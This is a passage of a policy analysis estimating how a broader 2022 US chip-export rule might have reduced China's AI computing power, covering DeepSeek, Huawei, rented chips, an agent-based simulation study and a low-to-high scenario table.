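If DeepSeek used 3,000 H800s, it would have needed about 9,500 A100s to match them, since each H800 has about 3.2 times the processing power of an A100. That is about 5 percent of the almost 200,000 A100s China had bought before the rule. The A100s would have used more electricity and needed more engineering, although the connections between them were faster than those between H800s. DeepSeek might also have used smuggled H100s. A single broad rule would most likely have made DeepSeek's model later and more expensive.

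A laboratory also needs chips for more than the final training run. Its engineers test many designs first, and it then has to serve the finished model to users. A company can train a well-known model on a few thousand chips and still be short of chips for everything else. Chinese executives have described such shortages. Wang Qi, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that "the most severe problem" was limited computing resources, and that tighter American controls would widen the gap in AI adoption between the two countries.

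Rented chips probably mattered more for the best Chinese models than critics or defenders have acknowledged. Chinese companies could apparently use them for large training runs, because the chips exchange data with one another inside one data centre and very little has to travel to China. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data between countries, but Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asia. Rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, particularly for running models.

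A model's quality depends on more than computing power. The House committee says that DeepSeek and others also improved their models through distillation, which here means training them on the answers of American models. No version of the 2022 rule would have stopped that. A broad rule would probably have had a clearer effect on how many people could use Chinese models and how many experiments Chinese laboratories could run than on whether any particular model appeared.

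### Published counterfactuals and a simulation

Some experts have explicitly estimated the effects of different controls, but mostly not those of a single broad rule in 2022. Allen compares the actual controls with no controls. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been built in China if the Biden administration had not restricted exports. He also warns against drawing conclusions about such alternatives from a few anecdotes.

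The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If it sold China the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip that is still 12 times as powerful as an H20, the figure would fall below four. The forecast shows how much one decision about chip sales can change, but a ban with no smuggling is unrealistic. The result also does not apply to 2022, when Chinese companies were buying far less.

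*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) simulated the 2022 rule with 13 language-model agents playing the parties concerned, including the two governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers and the foreign toolmakers. It built each role from public records and had the agents lobby one another for ten rounds. The agents almost never changed position. They did so in one of 370 opportunities when running on DeepSeek-V3 and 13 of 390 on Qwen2.5-72B, both Chinese models. The agents playing American politicians supported wider controls, while those playing companies on both sides supported looser thresholds.

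In another test the agents could make deals. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which joined an American party with a Chinese one. When the researchers told each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese members.

We can learn very little about a broader rule from this exercise, because the agents responded to the real one and nobody varied its scope. The models also knew about later events. In one exchange, the agent playing the US government proposed lowering the thresholds to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had not yet announced when the rule came out. Le and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets of coalitions to the instructions. In their wider tests, separate agents were also worse than a single model at predicting whom a policy would help or harm. At most, the exercise describes what each party wanted.

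### A range

ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough estimate of a long-arm rule's effect by the end of 2025. Compliant chips, Huawei's chips and rented chips together are equivalent to about 2.1 million H100s, three-quarters of China's total. A broad rule would have permanently removed only part of that, and the percentages in the table are judgements about how much.

| Case | Compliant chips (400,000) | Huawei's chips (700,000) | Rented chips (1.03 million) | Net loss | Share of China's total |
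|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 percent | 25 percent | None | 375,000 | 13 percent |
| Middle | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 1.07 million | 38 percent |
| High | 75 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent | 1.6 million | 57 percent |

In the low case, smugglers replace half of the compliant chips, Huawei finds other memory for most of its products, and Washington does not restrict remote access. In the high case, BIS enforces the rule well and foreign companies obey it. The middle case seems most likely with ordinary enforcement.

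A rule limited to American companies would not have affected Huawei's supplies. With the middle case's percentages for compliant and rented chips, it would have removed about a quarter of the total, and nearly three-quarters of that reduction would have come from the limit on renting. Without that limit, the rule would have removed about 7 percent, and Huawei might have made up some of the loss.

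The range can also be expressed as a delay. New AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China's total grew at the same pace, a loss of 13 percent would set it back about two months, 38 percent about six months, and 57 percent about eleven. The delays would be longer if China's total grew more slowly, and Epoch AI has found that Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power is falling.

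Rented chips account for almost two-thirds of the difference between the low and high cases. They are also the least certain item, with ChinaTalk's 90 percent range running from 600,000 to 1.8 million. This advantage over the actual policy might not have lasted, because BIS can still cut off renting under its November 2026 rule. If it does, a broad rule's gain by 2027 would be mainly the chips and memory that China would never have received, about 550,000 H100 equivalents in the middle case.

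The next largest influence is how quickly Huawei could have managed without foreign HBM. If it had built chips around slower memory in 2024 instead of 2026, the low case would be nearer the truth. Smuggling affects the total less than its size suggests, because the estimate already counts the 452,000 smuggled chip equivalents that China has, and only additional ones would reduce the gain. Licensing sales of restricted chips would lower every case, and the table does not account for that.
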